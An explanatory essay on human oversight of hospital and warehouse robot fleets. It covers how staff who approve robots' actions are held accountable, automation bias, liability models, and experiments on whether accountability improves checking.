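# Human oversight of robot fleets and the accountability of the staff who approve their actions

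## What staff approve when robots work in fleets

A robot fleet is a group of robots that an organisation runs as one system, with shared software that assigns tasks and routes. Hospitals use fleets to carry medicines, meals and laboratory specimens. Warehouses use them to bring shelves of goods to the people who pick orders, and Amazon now has about a million robots, by BTW Media's count. Most of the time nobody steers the robots, but they depend on workers to load them, confirm deliveries, clear blocked paths and restart them after a fault. An approver is a worker who must give a robot the go-ahead before it acts or resumes, or whom the employer expects to stop it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the robots, such as the hospital or the warehouse operator, rather than their manufacturer.

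Some hospital pharmacies use TUGs, self-driving carts made by the company Aethon. The review *Use of Robots in Critical Care* describes a workflow in which a pharmacy technician summons a cart, enters the order of its stops and loads the medicines, and nurses unload them at their destination. The carts carried no controlled drugs or medicines for immediate use, so staff did not have to approve some of the riskiest deliveries. VUMC News describes a very simple approval on the wards, where a robot announces its arrival and leaves for its next delivery once staff have taken their supplies and pressed a green button.

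The same technician may also look after a machine that prepares intravenous drugs, such as Omnicell's I.V. Station. If it halts in the middle of a batch and prompts her to continue, she may need only one tap on a screen to approve, as she may for the cart, but here she is vouching for a dose rather than emptying or filling a drawer.

A technician on one of Amazon's robotic floors does more physical work. Low drive units lift shelves and carry them to picking stations, and goods fall off on the way. *Floor Health Predictive Support for Highly Automated Distribution Centers* (Stinson, 2019), an MIT thesis written with Amazon's support, describes floors the size of several American football fields with thousands of drive units. The technician uses a Kindle app that marks each disabled robot and each object that a robot's camera has detected. She picks a fault and puts on a safety vest. According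 to Amazon's *SRBRS Safety System Hardware Manual* (2021), she then holds a switch for at least a second and waits up to five seconds for a light to turn solid. When Fortune (2019) followed a worker who wore a belt with the same function, the nearest robots stopped and the others slowed down or changed their routes. The technician walks in, picks up the fallen item or frees the jam, and leaves so that the robots can use the area again.

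If she has to service a robot, Amazon requires lockout/tagout, which means cutting the machine's power and securing it in that state before anyone works on it. With the vest, the robots around her stop on a radio signal but keep their power.

### Four jobs under one name

"Human oversight" covers at least four jobs in these two workplaces, and they give the worker very different chances of catching a mistake.

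Staff have the best chance to change or stop a robot's action when they approve it beforehand. In *Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, participants in the nurse's role chose a room, typed a list of items, put them on the robot's tray and started the trip on a touchscreen. A nurse in that position can check the items and the destination before the robot leaves. It waits until she is ready, so the only time pressure comes from her other work. She can change the items, change the room or decide not to send the robot.

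Watching and intervening is harder. Scripps says staff at its hospital in La Jolla monitor ten TUGs on iPads, and Aethon, in *It’s more than a delivery robot*, advertises a command centre that monitors customers' robots around the clock. The watcher sees what the screen displays, and may have only a few seconds to notice a small error and act before it becomes a collision. She can halt or redirect the robot but cannot undo what it has already done. Much of the skill is in timing. In the experiment reported in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), each participant watched a simulated tracked robot explore a map and could intervene only once, choosing both the moment and the waypoints. The researchers also wanted to know whether operators, and novices in particular, would prefer a robot that explicitly asks for help.

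Answering such a request is the third job. The robot has already stopped, so the worker doesn't have to spot the problem herself. She sees an alert, perhaps with a location and a fault code, and then whatever she can make out when she reaches the robot. Usually she can only clear the path, let the robot resume, or take it out of service. How long she has depends on what the robot is carrying and what it is blocking. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, simulated a hospital with an assumed deadline of 25 minutes for a specimen and 35 for a medicine, and in their model a robot that waits for staff can do nothing else. The worker also has other demands on her time. Riek, a roboticist at the University of California, San Diego, and her co-authors put interruptions in emergency departments at as many as one every six minutes.

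Robots' alerts are sometimes answered by people outside the building. According to Yardi's *Medical Robots*, a support team in Pittsburgh responds to alerts from TUGs. This probably spares ward staff a good deal of work, but it also creates a new risk that nobody deals with a problem, since the nurse beside the stalled cart and the technician in Pittsburgh can each assume the other is handling it.

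The last job is reviewing records afterwards. At the warehouses that Stinson studied, a remote support team spent much of its time tracing why a floor had slowed down. A reviewer has dashboards and logs, and hours or days to read them. She can change rules, training or software, but she cannot change the event itself. Her evidence can be poorer than it looks. Supervisors had a "floor rating" that started at 100% and lost 9.09 points for each of eleven measures that the floor breached. The dashboard listed twenty measures, and Stinson could not establish why those eleven counted or why they counted equally. Many slowdowns went away without special intervention, but the support team still assigned causes to them.

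"She approved it" is therefore a fair description of the nurse who loaded the tray, but not of someone who was monitoring ten carts on an iPad and missed one.

### What changes when one robot becomes a fleet

Robots in a fleet share software. Amazon says its drive units decide their own movements but take overall direction from central planning software. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) goes further and defines a fleet as robots that all run the same control policy, a learned rule for choosing actions. If that rule causes one robot to misread a glass door, the others will misread glass doors too. A worker who approves one robot's request has judged only that case. Workers on other floors may be getting the same request because of the same flaw, and none of them can see the pattern.

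Faults also spread by physical contact. Stinson described how a spill can go undetected for some time while robots drive through it and track it around the floor, until several of them fail. The technician then receives several separate alerts that all have the same cause.

Requests for help also arrive together. Siwek and Świetlicka built a simulation from 33,079 real transport requests at the University Medical Center Freiburg. They put every robot's need for loading, receiving, coordination, cleaning and recovery into the same queue as the porters' own trips. One robot took up about 29 minutes of staff time per 100 beds per day, and four took up about 100 minutes. Late or incomplete deliveries rose from 6.60% with no robots to 6.98% with two and 7.42% with four, even though the simulated porters were busy less than half the time before robots were added. The researchers assumed the failure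 rate (2% of trips) and the average recovery time (12 minutes), so the percentages are weak evidence about any real hospital. It is still believable that adding robots delays deliveries, because they all need help from the same staff.

Staff with a different main job feel this most. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a study of street delivery robots, found that shop and restaurant workers acknowledged arrival alerts, loaded food, split large orders between robots and called for backup units through an "SOS" function, all while serving customers. "I'm alone at the counter and can't keep up," one of them said. A nurse who is responsible for a robot cart between patients is in much the same position.

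Robohub proposes letting robots request help and having software decide which human goes to which robot, on the grounds that people cannot monitor several robots well and get tired. The proposal is meant for fleets with ten or more robots per person, and it was tested in simulations with 100 robots and 10 "algorithmic humans". Separate empirical studies examine how many robots a real person can attend to at once, known as fan-out. The simulated humans all follow one fixed policy. They do not hurry or skim, and they act the same whether or not anyone will ask about their decisions later, so simulations of this kind cannot show deployers whether accountability matters.

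In a warehouse, too, one approval can change the effect of another. Stinson describes two technicians who enter the same floor from opposite sides and meet in the middle. Each has closed off a strip for good reason, but together the closures cut the floor in half and trap robots on both sides. Neither could easily have known, because someone standing at floor level sees only a few feet into the field. The worker whom Fortune interviewed said of the robots, "you can hear them moving around, but you can't see them." The person who answers a request usually hasn't seen what happened in the minutes before it, which may explain why the request was made.

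### Who has the duty, who explains and who pays

People tend to confuse responsibility, accountability and liability once something goes wrong. Responsibility is the duty to do a task, in this case to check a robot's action. Accountability is having to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can reward or punish it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm.

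Suppose a delivery robot stops in a hospital corridor at night. A porter releases it, it rolls into a patient's walking frame, and the patient falls. The porter is responsible because she had a duty to look along the corridor first. The head of logistics is accountable for the roster, which left one porter to cover four floors, and the chief executive calls him in to justify it. A court then orders the hospital, which is liable, to compensate the patient.

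The hospital could instead put the porter's name in the log beside each release and call her in whenever a release goes badly. She would then be accountable as well as responsible. An "accountable approver" is a person in that position.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) make a related distinction between the principal, who grants a system its objective and authority, and the operator, who may approve, monitor or take over on the principal's behalf. In this story, the hospital is the principal, the porter is the operator, and the patient is neither. Zhu and Cai also warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and the same caution applies to a green button on a cart.

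### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists who studied pilots in the 1990s divided the resulting mistakes into commission errors, which are following a machine's wrong advice when other available evidence contradicts it, and omission errors, which are missing a problem because the machine did not report it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes the classic commission error, which comes from a simulated engine fire. When an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the healthy engine, 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

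A nurse might make a commission error when a robot cart's screen shows that the drawer holds medicine for the patient in bed 4, and she confirms this even though the label on the bag in her hand has another patient's name. A warehouse technician might make an omission error when his app lists no faults, and he walks past wet wheel tracks at the edge of the floor without doing anything about them. The second case is realistic according to Stinson's account, because the app leaves out any spill that no robot has detected.

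Jovchevski and colleagues count a mistake as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available to the person. The wet tracks at the edge count as available evidence, but a spill deep inside the fenced floor does not, because the technician cannot see it. If he misses the spill, he has not been careless. They would also exclude mistakes by someone with an unreasonable workload.

They distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they look and still defer to the machine. The nurse shows the weak form if she skips the label, and the strong form if she reads it but decides that the system must know better. Accountability seems more likely to help with the weak form, because it gives her a reason to look. It might even make the strong form worse, if following the machine is easier to defend afterwards.

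### Better checking, or only someone to blame?

Does naming an accountable approver improve the checking, or does it only settle who takes the blame?

Accountability may lead staff to check more carefully. One leading account of automation bias is that people accept a machine's cue because it saves them work. Reading a label takes a few seconds longer than just pressing a button, and a nurse who expects to explain her decision has a reason to spend those seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, list how accountability for a task is distributed as one factor that affects how often the bias occurs.

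However, many approvers have little means of checking what they approve. The technician cannot see the spill, and the porter has four floors and a queue of requests to handle. Holding them accountable for the outcome does not give them more evidence, time or choice. It may make them what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, people who take the blame for a system they had little control over. It could also give the deployer less reason to fix the roster or the app, since the deployer can already blame the person named in the log.

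Both accounts could be true in the same building, for different requests. Comparing the share of wrong requests that approvers refuse before and after their employer makes them answer for their decisions would help to tell the two apart. The comparison also has to count the sound requests they refuse, because a worried approver can improve her record by refusing everything, which would leave the robots in the corridor with undelivered medicines.

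## A model of when an accountable approver will check

Looking along the corridor before releasing a robot takes a hospital porter a little time, and usually nothing goes wrong if she doesn't look. A small model can show when looking is worth her while. Its figures are invented for illustration.

Let p be the chance that an action sent to the approver is wrong, and d the chance that a check reveals the error. Assume that every wrong action she approves does harm, and that her checks never flag a sound one. Let q be the chance that someone traces the harm to her, L her personal loss if they do, and c the burden of a check on her, mostly the time it takes.

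If she approves without checking, she loses p × q × L on average. If she checks, she pays c every time and still loses p × (1 − d) × q × L on average, because she misses some of the wrong actions. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × d × q × L > c

Suppose d is 0.8, q is 0.5 and c is $0.20, about thirty seconds of work at $24 an hour. If one request in 1,000 is wrong, she checks if L exceeds $500. If the robots improve until only one request in 100,000 is wrong, she checks only if L exceeds $50,000, so keeping her checking as the robots improve requires a heavier penalty.

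Her skill may also fade. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a preprint from a compliance consultancy, assumes that people lose the ability to oversee a system precisely when it works well, and that nobody can see this in the output. If d fell to 0.4 as the robots improved, the penalty would have to exceed $100,000.

The hospital should not necessarily want the same checking. For everyone affected taken together, a check is worth making if p × d × H exceeds its cost, where H is the total harm that a wrong action does. Suppose a check costs 20 cents and H is $10,000. The check prevents $8 of harm on average when one request in 1,000 is wrong, but only 8 cents' worth when one in 100,000 is. For a medicine that could kill a patient, H is far larger, and the check may still be worthwhile at the lower error rate. The error rate can also rise sharply for a short time even if its long-run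 average is low. If a faulty software update made a third of all requests wrong for one afternoon, an approver used to years of sound requests would have no reason to look more closely that afternoon.

### Defensive stopping

The porter can also refuse a request. Let b be the penalty she bears for an unjustified refusal, perhaps complaints from the ward or a missed delivery target, and assume there is no penalty for a justified one. Nearly all requests are sound, so if she refuses them all, her average penalty is about b per request.

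With one wrong request in 1,000 and a personal loss of $50,000, approving unchecked costs her $25 on average and checking costs $5.20. Only 20 cents of that is the check itself. The other $5 comes from the wrong actions that she would approve even after checking. If b is under $5.20, refusing everything is her cheapest choice. Here are the costs per request if b is $1:

| Personal loss (L) | Approve unchecked | Check first | Refuse everything | Cheapest for her |
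|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.05 | $0.21 | $1.00 | Approve unchecked |
| $5,000 | $2.50 | $0.70 | $1.00 | Check first |
| $50,000 | $25.00 | $5.20 | $1.00 | Refuse everything |

The approver checks only when the penalty L is between $500 and $8,000. The upper limit exists because her checks miss some errors. A heavier penalty makes those errors more expensive, and she can avoid them only by refusing requests. This is defensive stopping, in which an approver refuses sound requests to protect herself from blame. If her checks were perfect, checking would cost her 20 cents whatever the penalty, so there would be no upper limit.

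If a check reveals very little, no penalty will make her check. Checking can be her cheapest choice only if d × b exceeds c, which here requires d to be above 0.2. Below that, she approves everything while L is under $2,000 and refuses everything once it is higher. A deployer that sees staff approving requests without checking, and responds with a harsher penalty, could end up with a stalled fleet and no extra checking.

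### What the deployer sets

The porter decides only whether to check, approve or refuse. The hospital influences everything else. It sets c through the roster, since half a minute at a robot is harder to spare when one person covers four floors. It affects d through the information it gives her, such as a camera view of the corridor, and p through the robots it buys and how well it maintains them. Delivery quotas raise b, because they make every refusal count against her. The hospital also strongly influences q and L, because it decides whose name goes in the log and what happens to that person afterwards.

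Psychologists' findings are consistent with this. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) draws on research that traces automation bias partly to organisational and contextual factors, which the paper describes as under the deployer's control. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list available time, resources and clear responsibilities among the conditions for effective oversight.

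This is the basis of the economic argument for making the deployer liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law for the principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the least cost. Suppose a camera would raise d from 0.8 to 0.9. With H at $10,000 and one wrong request in 1,000, it would prevent about $1 of harm per checked request, or $1,000 a day in a hospital with 1,000 checked requests a day. A hospital that pays for the harm can weigh that saving against the price of the camera. If the porter pays, the hospital saves nothing by installing the camera, and she can't install it herself. Threatening her with a heavier penalty is also much cheaper for the hospital than hiring a second porter.

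The obvious reply is that an organisation acts only through people, and people need reasons to take care. At the hospital, the porter is the one who has to look along the corridor. If a court orders the hospital to compensate a patient and nothing happens to the porter, L is zero and she has no selfish reason to check. Economists have studied this problem since Bengt Holmström's 1982 work on teams, which *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises. When people produce something jointly and nobody can observe how hard each of them works, they generally put in too little effort, however they divide the proceeds. Getting them to work harder may take monitoring, penalties or some other device. Shavell's framework also supports the reply, because a party with no exposure tends to take too little care, and that applies to approvers as well as hospitals.

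I think the reply shows that somebody must give the porter reasons to check, but it doesn't show that she should bear the loss.

A liable hospital has its own motives to train the approver, watch how she works and discipline her if she is careless. It also pays if the roster makes checking impossible. The hospital can encourage checking without a large penalty. If it added harmless test requests so that one request in 100 was wrong, a personal loss of just over $50 would be enough to make checking worthwhile for her.

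### Models of liability shared between makers and users

Most published models divide liability between the maker of a machine and its user, and they treat the user as one person who both buys the machine and checks its output. In a hospital, however, the nurse checks the cart's output but the hospital buys the cart. A result in favour of "user liability" therefore does not necessarily support holding the nurse liable.

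In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) model a maker who chooses how accurate an algorithm will be and a user who chooses how much effort to put into her own judgement. If she knows how accurate the algorithm is, the best rule makes her bear all the liability. She will pay less for a product that exposes her to claims, so the maker has a reason to invest in accuracy. If she overestimates its accuracy, she puts in too little effort and the maker can exploit her mistake. Moving some of the liability to the maker can then improve the algorithm and, under certain conditions, increase her effort. In the checking model, a porter who makes the same mistake, believing that one request in 10,000 is wrong when the truth is one in 1,000, won't check until L exceeds $5,000.

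The pair's earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (2024), deals with users who become less attentive as machines become more autonomous. In its invented example, a person without the machine has to act every time, and the expected harm each time is 10. With a partly autonomous machine, she steps in 60% of the time, and the expected harm each time she does is 20 because she is less attentive. With a highly autonomous one, she steps in 20% of the time and the harm is 30. Overall expected harm is therefore highest with the partly autonomous machine, at 12, compared with 10 without a machine and 6 with the highly autonomous one. The partly autonomous machine still lowers total costs because it saves her work.

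A maker that pays for none of this harm earns more from the partly autonomous machine (a profit of 11, against 7). If it pays for all the harm, it earns more from the highly autonomous one, but it can do better still by raising the price and selling only to users who foresee their own inattention. When Obidzinski and Oytana let users work at staying attentive, those who know that their attention slips try harder as their share of the liability grows. Penalties are therefore a poor fix for inattention in people who don't expect to lose concentration, because they won't guard against it.

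Under a negligence rule, the user pays only if she was careless. In an earlier model, Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) found that making the maker strictly liable could stop users from exercising judgement at all, whereas a negligence rule generally produced the best outcome where courts could use one. They exclude the rule from their 2025 model because nobody in that model can observe the user's mental effort. Real approvals often have the same difficulty, since the log records that the nurse pressed the button but not whether she read the label first.

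*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) assumes that courts can recognise negligence. Under its rule, an operator who was careless, for example by ignoring a robot's alerts, pays for the harm, and a careless victim bears his own loss. If both took due care, the maker pays even if the robot had no defect. Shavell proposed that damages for accidents between automated vehicles should go to the state, but Guerra and colleagues object that victims would then have no reason to sue. Guerra and colleagues also assume that human care is less effective when robots are safer, so the efficient amount of care falls as robots improve, much as the value of a check falls with p.

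They put the remaining liability on the maker partly because a maker can influence operators' incentives more easily than operators can influence the maker's. A maker can charge operators more for heavy use, but operators have no comparable way to make the maker do more research. Similarly, a hospital can train, supervise or discipline a porter, but she can't make it hire another one. Parisi's *Liability or no liability?* extends residual liability from robot makers to other third parties.

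Under their rule, the maker escapes liability if it can prove that the operator was negligent, so it has a reason to build robots that record what operators do. Guerra and colleagues count this as an advantage because it encourages care. But for a nurse who approves robots' actions with little time and a poor screen, the recording mainly raises q.

An approver's incentive to check also depends on how much she can pay. In a 2005 model by Hay and Spier, which Obidzinski and Oytana discuss, users should bear full liability if they can afford it, and the maker should cover whatever they can't pay. Obidzinski and Oytana assume in their own model that users can pay in full. A warehouse worker on an hourly wage could not pay $50,000, so the threat of a larger award would give her little more reason to check. The case for full user liability is therefore much stronger for a hospital or a warehouse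 company than for their staff.

### How much the approver adds

An approver can only catch a mistake if she knows something that the machine doesn't. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much a person contributes. They separate a person's duty to do a task from her causal responsibility, which is her actual influence on the outcome. When the person makes the final choice, their measure of causal responsibility is

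H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

where X is the person's action, Y is the machine's output, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The top line is how uncertain her action remains to someone who already knows the machine's output, and the bottom line is how uncertain it was to begin with.

For example, a light might turn red for half the crates on a conveyor belt and green for the rest. A worker who rejects every red crate and accepts every green one scores 0%, because the light determines all her decisions. If her decisions are unrelated to the light, she scores 100%. If she goes against the light for one in ten crates of each colour, she scores 47%, and for one in a hundred, 8%. The score measures her influence, whether or not it is good, so she would also score 100% by tossing a coin.

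Douer and Meyer therefore calculate the score for a person who makes the best possible use of all the information. The score falls as the machine's ability improves and rises as the person's does. In their example, an autonomous weapon asks an operator to authorise or abort an attack. The score drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects.

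Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on 60 students, who played factory inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A light also classified each item, red for defective and green for intact. The more accurate of two lights turned red for 87% of defective items and 13% of intact ones. Students for whom the lengths overlapped heavily should have scored 12% with this light, but they scored 46%. They trusted their own poor view too much, and their extra involvement made the inspection worse than if they had simply followed the light.

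The scoring in this experiment also shows how penalties lead to defensive stopping when evidence varies in strength. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one, and 40% of the items were defective. Without the light, the best policy was to reject any item whose length was more typical of defective items than of intact ones. With a 20-point penalty for accepting a defective item, the best policy would have been to reject even an item whose length was six times as typical of intact items as of defective ones.

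A large personal penalty can also lead the approver to reject good advice. In Douer and Meyer's earlier calculations for a machine three times as good as the person, the person's score is under 10% if the two weigh mistakes alike, but 40–50% if they set very different thresholds for acting. A nurse who fears for her job and a robot tuned for punctual deliveries could differ in this way. She would overrule the robot more often, which would raise her score even though she had no new information.

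### What a penalty cannot change

The checking model treats d as fixed, which is realistic for many approvals because a penalty can change how willing people are to check, but not their eyesight, their knowledge or the time they have. The warehouse technician can't see the spill, so d is zero and no value of L makes checking worthwhile.

The model also leaves out most of what people care about. Many nurses would read the label without any threat because they don't want to hurt a patient, so the L they need may be zero. Other people dread a rare, ruinous loss far more than its expected value suggests, so they might start refusing sound requests at lower penalties than the table shows. Douer and Meyer's model also ignores time. It can give the same score to a person who must authorise every action and one who can only abort actions, though the second may have just seconds to act. Experiments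 are needed to test whether people who expect to answer for their decisions check more carefully, and whether that helps them notice more.

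## Experiments that make the checker accountable

We can better judge whether accountability improves checking if we know how well people check without it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving circle, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. These students knew that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and that the map and gauges were always right.

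The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students who watched the instruments themselves missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong directions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid still raised overall scores, from 83.68 correct responses out of 100 to 88.67. But the extra mistakes came on the events that the aid got wrong, which are the events a deployer needs an approver for.

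The students guessed that the aid's directions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed two-thirds of the wrong ones. Those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and a higher one for commission errors. However, the students answered these questions after the flights, and those who had followed the aid all session may simply have been describing what they had done. The correlations therefore may not mean that handing the responsibility back would reduce errors.

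Skitka ran a second experiment to test why people follow a direction that a reliable gauge contradicts. She asked 70 students to imagine that a cockpit computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. In each of 18 versions of the problem, she told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. The students nearly always went with the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and then choosing to trust the computer.

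If this is true, it is good news for accountability, because people who have a reason to check can do so. It matches the weak form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. However, the written problem was much easier than the simulator, because it showed the students the conflict directly and they had no joystick to manage at the same time.

### A second person, an order and a reminder

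A deployer that doubts whether an approver is checking properly might add a second approver, order the first to verify, or put a reminder on her screen. Skitka tested all three measures with 144 students, of whom 48 flew alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot watched the same display and worked through two-digit multiplication problems. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring.

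A third of the crews were told that they could verify the aid's directions, and another third were told that they had to. The remaining third were also told to verify, and were taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" with every direction.

Only the explanation made a significant difference. Crews who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directions, compared with 3.31 for crews told only that they must verify and 3.84 for crews told that they could. The explanation did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all crews. With 32 crews in each training group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the order to verify.

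The order gave the students a duty to check, which is the closest this experiment comes to naming a responsible approver. But nobody was going to ask them to explain a lapse, so the result provides evidence about responsibility but little about accountability.

Psychologists had reasons to expect the second person either to help or to make things worse, because people often perform familiar tasks better in company but also tend to put in less effort when they share a job. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The co-pilots also had sums to do, and they saw the same wrong direction at the same moment as the pilots. Hospitals' independent double checks of medicines are supposed to avoid that last problem. A nurse and a remote technician who both receive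 a stalled cart's alert are more like the student pilots and co-pilots.

A parallel NASA study found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots too, although it had no solo pilots for comparison.

### Accountability imposed by the experimenter

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups showed less automation bias than students who were not accountable. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses of attention, and commission errors to both overlooking information and believing that the aid had better judgement. This qualifies the conclusion from the engine-fire problem, because some of the students who followed a wrong direction may have trusted the machine more than their own reading of the gauges,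 and having to explain themselves would not necessarily correct that.

Shah and Bliss (2017) reached a similar result with 52 students and decision aids that were 60% or 80% reliable. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites both experiments as evidence that accountability reduces omission and commission errors and improves people's supervision of automation.

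These aids were far less reliable than a working robot fleet would have to be. People using an aid that is wrong four times in ten soon learn that it is worth checking. With the checking model's invented figures, a checker must stand to lose more than $1.25 personally for checking to be worthwhile if 40% of requests are wrong, and more than $500 if one in 1,000 is. Modest accountability could therefore change students' behaviour in a laboratory without changing a porter's.

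The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator where they could make errors of both kinds. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation had checked it more often and made fewer errors.

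The data cannot show that feeling accountable makes pilots check their instruments more, because the researchers controlled the demands they placed on the pilots but not how accountable each pilot felt. Conscientiousness may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check her instruments, in which case persuading a careless colleague to feel more accountable would achieve nothing. The influence could also run the other way, since a pilot who has just caught two faults may find it easier to say that she felt accountable for catching them.

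A hospital survey would have the same difficulty. Suppose it found that porters who feel accountable release fewer robots into occupied corridors. Those porters might all work the day shift, when better light and a second porter on the floor could also explain the result. To test the effect of accountability, the hospital would have to make some porters accountable, leave others as they were, and compare the two groups. Mosier and colleagues made that comparison with pilots and found no significant difference.

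The finding about felt accountability also appears in more than one publication. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports it for one sample of students and one of commercial pilots, and *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports it for two samples. Given the shared team and the dates, these are probably overlapping accounts of the same experiments, so they should not count as independent replications. The first paper's abstract gives testing "accountability pressures" as the aim but reports results only by how accountable people felt.

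Imposed accountability may have affected students and not pilots because the pilots were already accountable. An airline pilot answers to her employer and can lose her licence, so having to justify herself to a researcher adds little. A student taking part for course credit has hardly anything at stake until the researcher asks for a justification. If this explanation is right, naming an accountable approver will affect nurses less than it affected students, because nurses also have a professional licence to protect. This is only a guess, and the study of pilots could also have missed a small effect.

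### Accountability without a supervisor in the room

Researchers were present in most of the earlier experiments, but a porter who releases a robot at night usually has no manager beside her. Wilkins tested whether accountability works when no researcher is present. Forty people played a resource-management game with a computer agent. Half expected an interview afterwards about their decisions, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data.

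León, Chiou and Wilkins appear to report the same experiment in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*. People who expected to justify themselves shared more with the agent. The players' scores and the agent's scores also differed between the two groups, but the combined scores and people's ratings of their workload did not differ significantly.

This shows that merely expecting an interview can change what people do. It doesn't show whether they did it better, since sharing more is not the same as checking more carefully. The groups also differed in more than accountability, because Wilkins told one that it would have to explain itself and the other that nobody was recording its choices.

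Wilkins tried to measure felt accountability by asking people how prepared they were to justify their decisions to an interviewer. The two groups gave similar answers, even though the imposed demand changed behaviour. But a person who takes the interview seriously might well feel less prepared for it, so the question may not have measured felt accountability. Among the pilots, by contrast, higher self-reported accountability went with better behaviour. An employer who wants to know whether accountability is working should probably count how many checks staff make rather than survey them.

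Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because most of the experiments were short. A hospital would need it to last for years.

### Telling physicians that they are responsible

In the most recent experiment on assigning responsibility, reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) recruited 105 licensed hospital doctors in China through an online research platform and analysed the results of the 96 who passed attention checks. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from the national medical licensing examination.

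For each case, the doctor first gave a diagnosis and said how confident she was. She then saw a diagnosis and a rationale from GPT-5.2, a language model. If the two diagnoses agreed, she went on to the next case. If they differed, she was asked whether she wanted to revise hers, and she then gave her final answer and her confidence in it.

The four groups received different messages about responsibility. The table gives the paraphrases from the trial protocol, which is also titled *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. The last column shows the gap between doctors' confidence and their accuracy, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

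| Group | Message | Final accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | The doctor alone is responsible for the final decision, with or without AI | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | The doctor and the AI system share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | When the diagnoses conflict, verify the information and take responsibility for the decision | 71.7% | 0.040 |

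ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), the trial's entry in a public registry, adds that doctors in the full-responsibility group were told they were responsible for the consequences as well as the decision. Liu and Wu describe the statements as dividing accountability between doctors and the AI's developers, while the protocol and the registry refer to the AI system itself. The distinction matters because a developer, unlike a program, can be held accountable for a mistake.

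The full-responsibility group, which is the closest parallel to a hospital naming an approver, did no better than the control group. The difference was 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.9 to +9.8. The trial therefore gives no evidence that a statement of full responsibility improves diagnosis, but it does not rule out a benefit of almost ten points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of five points, the trial would have needed about 160 doctors in each group instead of 24. The doctors in the control group presumably also knew that a diagnosis is the doctor's responsibility, so the others may have learned nothing new from the statement.

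Sharing responsibility equally with the AI may have made doctors perform worse. Their final accuracy was 9.6 points lower than the control group's, although the gap could be due to chance (P=.07), and the mismatch between their confidence and accuracy was clearly worse. Liu and Wu suggest that these doctors left some of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. Until someone measures that, a hospital has some reason not to tell its nurses that they share responsibility for a delivery with the robot.

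### Why did the prompts at disagreements work?

The dynamic group's final diagnoses were correct 12.5 percentage points more often than the control group's. The confidence interval runs from 4.3 to 20.7 points, so the result would be unlikely if the prompts had no effect. Liu and Wu interpret it as evidence for reminding doctors of their responsibility when they and the machine disagree.

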